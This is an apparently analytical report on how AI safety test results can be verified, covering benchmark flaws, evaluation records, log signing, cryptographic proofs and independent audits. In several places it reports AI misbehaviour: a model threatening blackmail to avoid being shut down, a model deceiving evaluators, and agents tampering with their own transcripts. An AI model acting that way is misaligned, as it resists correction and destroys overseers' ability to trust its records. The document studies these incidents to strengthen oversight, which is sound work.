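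In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. The announcement came about 18 months after the screening that was supposed to remove bad tasks.

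The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and it doesn't show how many of the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't examine are faulty. OpenAI looked only at tasks that models were failing. This approach is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because a wrong solution that a lenient test accepts is counted as a pass. Fixing only the faults OpenAI looked for could therefore only raise scores.

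OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models failed because the tests were bad. But its finding about training data makes its own past scores less impressive, which counts in favour of its honesty. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

No independent body seems to have checked OpenAI's audits. Epoch rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026, but its page cites OpenAI's audit, so the rating may not be independent. In a proper check, programmers who don't know how any model did would review a random sample of all 500 tasks, including both those that models passed and those they failed.

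### METR's time horizons

An evaluator can run a sound test and then analyze the results incorrectly. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of many lengths. The newest models complete most of the tasks, so there are few failures to show where the curve should bend, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, along with a fix that lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The fix came within about two months of the January table it corrected. That table put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, which a full 20% cut would reduce to 256 minutes.

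The error was real but modest. METR had estimated in January that horizons were doubling every 89 days, and at that pace a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress. The cut is also much smaller than the uncertainty METR already reports, which is clear from its three very different values for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who quoted a single horizon to the minute made a bigger mistake than METR did. Refitting the same results with several plausible curves before publication would have shown how much the horizons depended on the choice of curve.

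### Weak controls in tests for scheming

In July 2025, a year before its own incident, UK AISI's researchers criticised other people's analysis, arguing that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated interpretations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how they compared this work to research in the 1970s, when scientists excited by the idea of talking to apes read too much into stories about chimps using sign language.

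A control condition in this kind of test is the same scenario with the suspected cause removed. If a model lies to avoid being shut down, the lying should stop or become rarer when there is no threat of shutdown. Without that comparison, the researchers can't rule out that the model was just following its instructions or playing along with a story.

An Anthropic study drew this sort of criticism. Its researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that when a model found a harmless way out, the researchers closed it off, until the harmful option looked like the best one. He argued that the model could still have refused and accepted being replaced.

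Several researchers in this area objected to the critique. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that people were lumping his work in with the weak studies, and UK AISI had in fact credited his 2024 experiment with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reader might think. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the researchers had been completely open about stress-testing the models and weren't necessarily to blame for misleading headlines.

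These replies narrow the critique but don't refute it. UK AISI had already written that not all of its points applied to every paper. An elaborate set-up can show that a model is able to blackmail someone, which is worth knowing, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right question is how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely. Mindermann agreed that machine learning researchers need better training in experimental design, but he thinks quick exploratory work is still necessary because models change so fast.

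Nobody designed the July 2026 runs to produce deception, but Mythos 5 deceived people anyway, which makes it harder to claim that models do such things only in stories written to provoke them. But UK AISI's faulty prompts had accidentally done roughly what Lynch did on purpose, by making the legitimate options look unavailable. The incident also had no control condition, since it wasn't an experiment. UK AISI wrote that it couldn't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

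### Who looks worse for admitting it

In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman of Fathom and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University point out that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. They use this to argue for licensed outside verifiers, a proposal that Fathom promotes.

Their point about disclosure is right, but the Irregular cases are a poor example of labs evaluating themselves, because an outside company ran the tests and a developer found the fault. If anything, the cases show that outside evaluators need checking too, and that a developer with full records can be good at it. No regulator or independent auditor found the error in any of the cases here. Usually the evaluator rechecked its own work, or a developer rechecked it because it had a stake in the results.

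The errors also don't all bias results in the same direction. Wrong answer keys made models look weaker than they were, while METR's original curve made them look stronger. A verifier therefore can't correct for evaluators' mistakes by discounting everything they publish by a standard amount.

Ranking evaluators by how many errors they have admitted would be worse still. Suppose two evaluators each publish 100 results. One gets 10 wrong, rechecks everything, finds 8 of the errors and corrects them in public. The other gets 30 wrong, rechecks almost nothing, finds 2 of the errors and corrects 1 in public. Counting corrections makes the careless evaluator look eight times better, although 29 of its published results are still wrong, compared with 2 of the careful one's.

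Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of AI incidents means little without the number of occasions on which one could have happened, because a rising count may only reflect more use or better detection. Anthropic gave both numbers, six runs out of 141,006. Irregular gave a rate but neither count behind it. UK AISI's rate, 10 runs out of 122, is far higher than Anthropic's, but the models it tested had open internet access by design and a task that some of them believed was impossible, so the comparison is very weak evidence of which organisation is more careful.

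Even the public record leaves out most of what a verifier would need. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. By 30 October 2026 it held 59 incidents, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. UK AISI took only ten days, while Google took at least 110. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases, and the exact model and version of the agents in only 12%. The ledger can include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to report, so the true median delay may be longer, and some incidents will never be disclosed.

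It is more useful to ask an evaluator how much of its old work it has rechecked, who rechecked it, and what share of the rechecked work was wrong. UK AISI says it is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it publishes its findings and the number of runs it examined, a verifier can estimate an error rate. An evaluator that has never rechecked its work can't provide such an estimate, even if it has no known errors.

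## How records show who ran a test and on what

To estimate how often an evaluator is wrong, a verifier has to know which results came from that evaluator. A developer or evaluator can identify the source of a result in three main ways. It can name the organisation that ran the test, give the tester a stable pseudonym (a made-up name or code kept across tests), or credit "external experts".

| Can a verifier... | Named organisation | Stable pseudonym | "External experts" |
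|---|---|---|---|
| look up a track record? | Yes | Yes, for work under that pseudonym | No |
| check conflicts of interest? | Yes, if the ties are public | Only through someone who knows the real name | No |
| spot the same evidence counted twice? | Usually | Yes, if the tester always uses the same pseudonym | No |
| ask questions? | Yes | Only through a go-between | Only through the developer |

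Naming the organisation helps most, but the name alone can hide that one person worked on two reports. If Redwood and METR had each published a report based on Ryan Greenblatt's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, a verifier who saw only the organisations' names could have counted the same evidence twice. Adding a code for each main tester next to the organisation's name would prevent this.

A pseudonym builds up a track record only if the tester can't abandon it. Otherwise a tester who makes an embarrassing mistake can switch to a new pseudonym with a clean history.

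When a record describes testers only as "external experts", a reader can't tell whether the same three people tested the developer's last five models, or whether one of them owns shares in the company. Only the developer vouches for these testers, so a verifier should treat their results roughly as first-party evidence.

### Protecting the testers

Red-teamers can have good reasons to keep their names out of a report. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee who helps an outside evaluator may fear for their job. A researcher who got past a model's safeguards may have broken the developer's terms of service. Someone who knows enough about biological weapons to test a model on them may not want strangers to know that. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let people report a flaw anonymously.

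A pseudonym also protects a tester less than it seems to. The field is small, and each new result under the same pseudonym gives readers another clue to who the tester is, such as their specialty or the dates they were working. A long track record is useful to verifiers, but it also makes the tester easier to identify.

A trusted third party, such as a university or a professional body, could reduce this conflict by holding the real names. It would work like this:

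1. The tester proves their identity to this registrar and declares their employers, funders and investments.
2. The registrar checks that the tester isn't already registered and issues a code, such as T-0417.
3. The tester puts the code on every result.
4. A verifier can ask the registrar limited questions, such as whether T-0417 has worked for a certain developer in the past two years.
5. The registrar passes technical questions to the tester and returns the answers.

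For testers at particular risk, the registrar could issue a new code for each project. It could still tell a verifier that two codes belong to one person, or how many of that person's earlier results needed correction.

The developer shouldn't be the registrar, because testers may need protection from the developer. Hackers and lawyers would also try to get the registrar's list of names, so the registrar should hold as little other information as possible. Testers should know in advance how it would respond to a court order.

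FLARE-AI, the flaw-reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets people write and download a report without identifying themselves to the system. Its privacy protections include one-way hashed reporter identifiers. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But if the identifier is simply a hash of an email address, a developer with a list of suspects could hash each address and look for a match. Mixing in a secret number before hashing prevents this, though reporters then have to trust whoever keeps the number.

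### A sample test record

A verifier needs to know more than who ran a test. The invented record below has the main fields a reader would need to interpret a result and check it later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source identifier | Harrow Evaluations; lead tester T-0417 |
| Relation to developer | Third-party; developer could redact trade secrets but not approve the text |
| Funder | Charitable grant; $20,000 of free model use from the developer |
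| Model version | Example-3, snapshot of 4 May 2026, with a hash of its weights |
| Safeguards | Biology filter off; ordinary refusal training; no added instructions |
| Test version | Laboratory Planning Test 2.1, run with harness version 0.9 |
| Number of runs | 20 planned, 20 started, 18 completed; runs 7 and 12 crashed |
| Result | Dangerous help in 3 of 18 completed runs |
| Dates | Tested 11–15 May 2026; record issued 20 May |
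| Log location | Held by Harrow; open to auditors on request; hash published |
| Corrections | 2 June: marking error in run 9; result changed from 4 to 3 |

Several of these fields would have cleared up confusion in real cases. OpenAI has given two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol the same name, and SecureBio's biology scores for Sol come from tests with the filters off. A reader of a summary could miss either fact. The free model use belongs under "Funder" even though no one paid any money.

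Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further and propose requiring disclosure of financial ties. They also want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The sample record, for example, might state that the result applies only to the 4 May snapshot. If the developer replaced that snapshot in July, readers would know not to apply the result to the new one.

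### Formats already in use

The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has made the largest attempt at a common format for evaluation results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a public database of more than 200,000 results in it. By contrast, people file a FLARE-AI report only when they have found a flaw, so it has no natural place for a clean result.

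| Field in the sample record | Every Eval Ever | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | Organisation that provided the result | Reporter identifier, required |
| Relation to developer | First-party, third-party or "self" | Reporter's connection to the system |
| Funder | None listed | None listed |
| Model version | Model identifier, required | System, required; version in the sample report |
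| Safeguards | None listed | None listed |
| Test version | Source of the test data and harness version, required | Steps to reproduce the flaw, optional |
| Number of runs | Sample count, optional | Statistical measures, optional |
| Dates | Date of the record required; date of the test optional | Required |
| Logs | Separate file with a checksum, optional | Evidence files, optional |
| Corrections | Linked records | Status updates |

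Neither format has its own field for the funder or the safeguards, although both can hold extra details. In Every Eval Ever, "self" means the people submitting the record ran the test. The format has no value for a contractor hired by the developer, so anyone recording Irregular's work would have to label it first-party or third-party, and either label would be misleading.

A third format, OpenEval, stores individual test questions and the models' responses. As described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the format requires the benchmark's version but makes the contributor's name and affiliation optional, so a valid record can leave out who supplied it.

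A good record format helps only if people fill it in. Every record in the Every Eval Ever database names the model, but about 98% of results don't identify the service through which the evaluator reached it. Batzner and colleagues weight the 31 source formats equally and find that only 23% of records include the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. Most of the results come from published papers, so the missing details may never have been public. Evaluators who enter their own results may leave out less.

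Those details can change a score greatly. LLaMA 65B, an early open model, had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testers used different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues also reran a test of matching product listings. The published records and their own each contained 1,000 examples with the same numbering but had no examples in common, because an update to a data-handling program had changed the order of the rows before the test drew its sample. A record that gave only the test's name and the number of examples would not have revealed the difference. The researchers found it by hashing the text of each question.

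The database never overwrites a record. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the two link to each other. A mistaken record stays in place with a retraction notice and a short reason, so readers can still see what earlier analyses relied on. This would have worked well when METR revised its time horizons, because people who had quoted the January values could have seen what replaced them.

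The database also warns contributors about likely duplicates, which are records with the same model, test, metric and evaluator. It wouldn't flag two evaluators who used the same questions, which is the more dangerous kind of double counting for a verifier. But if both evaluators stored their questions, a verifier could measure the overlap by comparing the hashes.

### Signing a record

Anyone who controls a record can change it later, unless there is some way for others to notice. A signed record provides one. The evaluator and the verifier go through four steps:

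1. Hash the log. The evaluator runs the complete log through a standard hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the log gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. Sign the hash. The evaluator has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash.
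3. Timestamp it. The evaluator sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. Alternatively, the evaluator enters the hash in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
4. Verify it. The verifier hashes the log again and checks that the result matches the published hash. The verifier then uses the public keys to check the evaluator's signature and the timestamp.

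If all the checks succeed, the log existed at the stated time, hasn't changed since, and was signed with the evaluator's key. The checksum in Every Eval Ever covers only the first step. Someone who alters a log can calculate a new checksum, but can't produce the evaluator's signature without the private key. Signatures also work with pseudonyms, because the registrar can list a public key next to the code T-0417 without revealing the name behind it.

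An evaluator can publish a log's hash while keeping the log private. It can also prove that a short extract is genuine without showing the rest, using a structure called a Merkle tree. The evaluator hashes every transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left, and publishes that hash. With 1,024 transcripts, it can later show that one of them belongs to the set by revealing that transcript and ten hashes. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have used this method to prove that each extract in their public report came from the transcripts they had received.

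It also matters when the evaluator hashes the log. Some of the agents in that attack tampered with parts of their own transcripts, and a hash made afterward would have matched the altered versions. If the software had hashed each entry as it arrived and sent the hashes to another machine, later changes would have been obvious. The hashes would still not have revealed entries that were false when written.

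### What a signature leaves open

A signed log can still contain false data. Gujarat's pollution auditors could have signed and timestamped the readings they invented, and the signatures and timestamps would have passed every check. Signing would only have made it harder for an auditor to deny later that they had submitted the numbers.

A signed record also doesn't show that the test was good. Scores based on FrontierMath's faulty answer key would have been wrong even if they had been correctly signed. People who understand the subject have to judge whether a test measures what it should.

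The developer or evaluator may also have dropped some runs and signed only the rest. The model in the log may differ from the one customers use, because the developer updated it, added filters or gave the evaluator a special version. Technical methods can help more with these last two problems.

### Committing to the runs in advance

In the earlier example, one clean report from an external evaluator that misses half of all problems lowered the verifier's estimate from 20% to about 12%. Five clean results would lower it to about 1% if the tests err independently. But if the evaluator runs the test five times and publishes only the cleanest result, it will have a clean result to publish 97% of the time even when the problem exists, so the verifier's estimate should fall only from 20% to 19.5%.

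The verifier can't tell these cases apart from one signed clean result. An advance commitment makes the difference visible:

1. Before testing, the evaluator writes a plan with the model version, the test, the scoring rule and a numbered list of runs.
2. It adds a long random string to the file, so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing, and publishes a signed and timestamped hash.
3. It runs the tests.
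4. It releases the plan and the random string with the results, either publicly or to an auditor.
5. The verifier hashes the plan, checks it against the earlier hash, and looks for a result for every run on the list.

If the plan lists 20 runs and the report covers 17, the evaluator has to explain the missing three. There may be a good reason, such as a crash. The hash reveals nothing about the questions before the test, so the developer can't train its model on them. Including the scoring rule in the plan also keeps the evaluator from quietly switching to a more flattering one later. The choice of rule can change the result, as when METR got three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting the same cheating attempts in three ways.

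An evaluator could exploit this method by publishing hashes of five plans and later revealing only one. A public register would help if it numbered each plan, recorded which model it concerned and set a date by which the evaluator had to reveal it or explain the delay. Readers would then at least see that four plans had not been revealed. Runs that appear in no plan are harder to detect. An outside evaluator's requests pass through the developer's systems, so the developer's usage records could reveal extra runs. For an internal red team, the developer holds all the records, so only an auditor with access to the developer's computing logs could check for extra runs.

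Expert red-teaming doesn't fit a fixed list of prompts, because each attack depends on the model's last reply. A plan could instead fix the number of testers, their hours and what counts as success. Evaluators also need to be able to change a bad plan. They can publish the amendment with a new hash and date, so that readers can see whether it came before or after the first results.

### Testing inside trusted hardware

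To show which model was tested, the parties can run the test on a computer that neither can interfere with. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly what software is running inside. This differs from the company attestations in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, in which people vouch for a fact.

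*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype. The auditor submits its test code and questions, and the developer submits its model, all encrypted. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't prepare for the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. The test runs inside a sealed area of the hardware, and the hardware signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. A customer whose requests also run on trusted hardware can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the tested model.

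The sealed prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model even then, on ordinary processors. The summary gives its cost as 2.2 times that of the same kind of processor without sealing and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs these models. But the researchers' price table shows that the 21.7 figure compares unsealed processors with a GPU. The sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a difference of about 48 times. The sealed version also produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a test that produced 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

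Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with the same protection could bring the extra cost down to about five times, but they hadn't built that version. At the time, such protection didn't extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need. The prototype also only had room for a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A developer can prove that it made the compressed model from the full one, but the full model might still answer a dangerous request that the compressed one refuses.

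Users must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. The protection may still be good enough for many audits, because breaking into a sealed processor is much harder than editing a spreadsheet.

### Proofs that don't reveal the model

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a hash, to its model's weights. For each answer, it then calculates a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that question. Anyone can check the proof, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining such proofs over a whole test set, so that a developer could prove a secret model's score.

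Until recently this was too slow to be practical for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to handle 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

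Another new system, Sable, proves every token of a reply and also handles random sampling. Solberg (2026) puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for all 520 of AdvBench's harmful requests would cost about $33.

| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | 32 billion |
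| Cost compared with ordinary use | About 48 times the price on a GPU | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| Longest text | Not stated | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparisons use different baselines, so the cost figures can't be used to rank the three systems. Sable provides no secrecy, so it can be used only on models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

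Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle to proving short tests. Length is a bigger obstacle, because many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens. Tests of what AI agents do over hours or days often matter most for safety, and neither FlashProve nor Sable has come close to proving one.

A second limit is that the proofs cover a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Companies normally serve models that use decimals and round slightly differently from one machine to another. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. With Sable, the most likely next token was the same at 86.3% of positions. Such differences may not affect a model's safety, but a developer would have to serve the whole-number version to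 prove that customers get exactly what the evaluator tested.

Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a shortened reply still passes FlashProve's check, so a developer could cut off a reply just before it turned dangerous and present a valid proof of the harmless part. Sable's proofs cover the point at which the model stopped. Neither kind of proof would cover separate filters that block requests before they reach the model. Nor would either show that a developer had submitted every answer, so the evaluator would still need a list of runs drawn up in advance.

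Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one offered to the public, but it hasn't announced plans to use the system for Claude. FlashProve requires the commitment to be renewed after about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design for commercial services, removes that requirement. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

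Verifiers who can accept weaker guarantees already have checks that need less computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) records a hash of the whole calculation and then opens a small part of it for inspection. Committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of the same model with an older system. But the protocol exposes some of the weights, and inspecting a small part can miss a change elsewhere. The method Ong and colleagues describe in *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in their own tests. The person checking needs a copy of the model, so the method would suit an auditor working inside a developer better than a customer.

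Most developers and evaluators could start signing their logs and committing to their runs now, since neither requires special hardware or changes to the model. It is harder to get them to agree on who keeps the register and who may open the logs.

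## How an independent audit of safety test results would work

Once auditors have access to the logs, they check whether the reported results are true and whether they support the claim based on them. This differs from running new tests. If a developer fabricated a clean result for a model that happened to be harmless, an outsider's new tests would also come out clean and would not reveal the fabrication, but an audit could. However, auditors could also confirm every detail of an honest test that was far too weak to find a real problem. A full audit therefore needs some new testing, after the auditors have worked out what the original tests did.

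METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is one of the fullest public examples so far of an independent audit. It examined *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of sabotage by the company's models at very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR checked the argument between 20 August and 28 October 2025, mostly using evidence Anthropic had gathered, and agreed that the risk was low.

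A more complete audit would have eight steps:

1. Fix the exact claim.
2. Obtain the full list of runs.
3. Match the tested version to the deployed one.
4. Read the raw logs.
5. Repeat a random sample of the tests.
6. Try stronger elicitation.
7. Interview staff.
8. Issue an opinion and state its limits.

### The claim, the runs and the model

An auditor can only check a claim that is specific enough to be shown false. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that the report didn't make clear how complex a task had to be, and suggested defining complexity by task length. This mattered because METR thought the claim didn't cover simple reasoning, such as silently recognising a test.

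The auditor also needs a dated copy of the claim, because the claim may change during the audit. Anthropic revised a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 during the review, so METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately.

Next, the developer gives the auditor a list of every run relevant to the claim, including crashed and abandoned ones. The auditor checks the list against the developer's computing records and, if the testers committed to a plan of runs in advance, against that plan. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors do in other fields.

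The auditor then checks that the model customers use is the one recorded in the test logs. The auditor has to compare the system prompt, filters and available tools as well as hashes of the weights, because changing any of these settings can make the same weights behave differently. The auditor can also send the same prompts to both versions many times and compare how the answers vary. A mismatch doesn't make the test result false, but the result may no longer support a claim about the product.

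### Reading the logs

A published score depends on a person or program marking the transcripts correctly. The auditor can mark a sample of them again without seeing the original marks, then compare the two sets of marks. Reading transcripts can also reveal problems that nobody was scoring, such as the attacks on real organisations in Irregular's hacking tests.

A single transcript may be millions of tokens long, so no auditor can read everything. An AI system can sort the transcripts first, but the auditor should then read a random sample of those it marked harmless, because any problems the system missed will be in that group.

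### How many tests to repeat

Auditors call repeating a test "reperformance". Suppose a developer reports thousands of results and 5% of them are wrong. If an auditor repeats *n* randomly chosen tests, each reported result has a 95% chance of being correct, so the probability that all of them are correct is 0.95 to the power *n*. With 59 tests, that probability is just under 5%, so the auditor has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong result.

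| Share of results that are wrong | Repetitions for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many results the developer reported. Even if there were only 200 results, 10 of them wrong, the auditor would still need 51 repetitions. But the calculation applies only if the auditor draws the sample at random, without the developer's help, after the developer has committed to the full list.

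A random sample can also miss the results that matter most. If a safety claim depends on 4 of 400 results, a random sample of 59 has a 53% chance of missing all four. It makes more sense to repeat every test the claim depends on and sample the rest.

Repeating a test easily exposes a wrong result when a program gives the same score every time, but a model's answers vary, so an honest result may not recur exactly. Suppose the auditor flags any result whose repeat falls outside a set range, and 5% of honest results get flagged by chance. Among 59 honest results, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. If the auditor widens the range so that only one in 1,000 honest results gets flagged, that probability falls to about 6%, but the auditor will miss more of the small errors.

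Rare misbehaviour is even harder to confirm by repeating a test. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is a 13% chance that 100 new runs will show no misbehaviour. Suppose an internal red team reported misbehaviour in 2 of 100 runs, and the auditor sees none in another 100. Even if nothing differed between the two sets, both bad runs would fall in the red team's 100 about 25% of the time. The auditor's result is therefore only weak evidence against the red team's report. The logs of the two bad runs are better evidence of whether the misbehaviour took place.

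The same caution protects developers when an audit finds more misbehaviour than they reported. If a developer reported no misbehaviour in 100 runs and the auditor sees three cases in another 100, all three would fall in the auditor's set by chance 12% of the time. With five cases, that drops to 3%, and the auditor should look for another explanation, such as a changed model or missing runs.

Other people can repeat a test only if the original testers share enough detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to replicate a test or its methods where feasible.

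### Stronger elicitation and questions for staff

The auditor should also try better prompts, more attempts and better tools than the original testers used. These can overturn a test result without changing the safety conclusion. METR thought Opus 4 could plausibly have done hour-long software tasks reliably with very expensive supporting software, such as a system that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts. The published tests hadn't tried this. But METR didn't think success would be strong evidence of sabotage risk, because the set-up was impractical and sabotage would probably require far more ability.

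Some facts about a model are easier to learn from the people who built it. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which outside testing would probably not have uncovered. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

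METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one of these interviews. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little corroboration. An auditor should choose most interviewees itself, including people who ran the tests and people who argued against the conclusion, and should speak to them without a manager in the room.

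An auditor can cover more topics by sending the company written questions. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions, along with five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. A company's answer remains an unverified claim until the auditor finds a record that supports it.

### What the opinion should say

The auditor's opinion should judge separately whether the tests took place as reported, whether repeating them produces the same results, and whether the safety conclusion follows from those results. A developer could report its tests accurately and get reproducible results but still draw a conclusion they don't support.

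METR similarly rated Anthropic's reasoning and evidence for each main claim, and separately stated whether it agreed. On the central claim about Opus 4, it agreed that the risk was very low, but found at least one significant flaw in the reasoning and at least one in the evidence. A summary that gave only METR's conclusion would omit these flaws.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused. This guards against what they call an abstraction error, in which someone treats a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. They also suggest that the auditor confirm that any audit summary the company publishes is fair. Readers of OpenAI's summary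 of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol would have benefited from such a confirmation.

### Checking the auditor

An auditor can be careless or lenient, so someone has to test the auditor too. One method is to plant faults in a copy of the records, for example by deleting runs, changing a few marks or swapping in logs from another version. If the auditor finds 8 of 10 planted faults, the best estimate of its detection rate is 80%, though with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Some auditors should get unaltered records, to measure false alarms.

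Testing an auditor with crude planted faults would overstate its ability. METR raised this problem with the hidden-objective experiments, which Anthropic had cited. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them showed little about whether the same auditors would catch rare or sophisticated ones.

A second team can also audit the same records without seeing the first team's findings. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first team's 12. The second team therefore seems to find about two-thirds of the faults, so its 10 findings imply a total of about 15. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about one undiscovered. If they had only 3 faults in common, the estimated total would be 40, with 21 undiscovered.

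This estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. But both teams will probably find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. It is therefore more useful as a warning when the teams' findings overlap little than as reassurance when they overlap a lot.

Random backchecks, which Gujarat used on its pollution auditors, are cheaper than repeating every audit. If a second team rechecks a random 20% of audits and always recognises a fake, an auditor who fakes five has a 67% chance of being caught at least once. The auditor shouldn't know which audits the second team will recheck.

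### Four levels of assurance

Few audits will be this thorough, so readers need to know how much a particular audit checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give loose cost estimates.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it could find | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, chains of thought, filters on or off, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
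| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, detailed logs, any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
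| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logging, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

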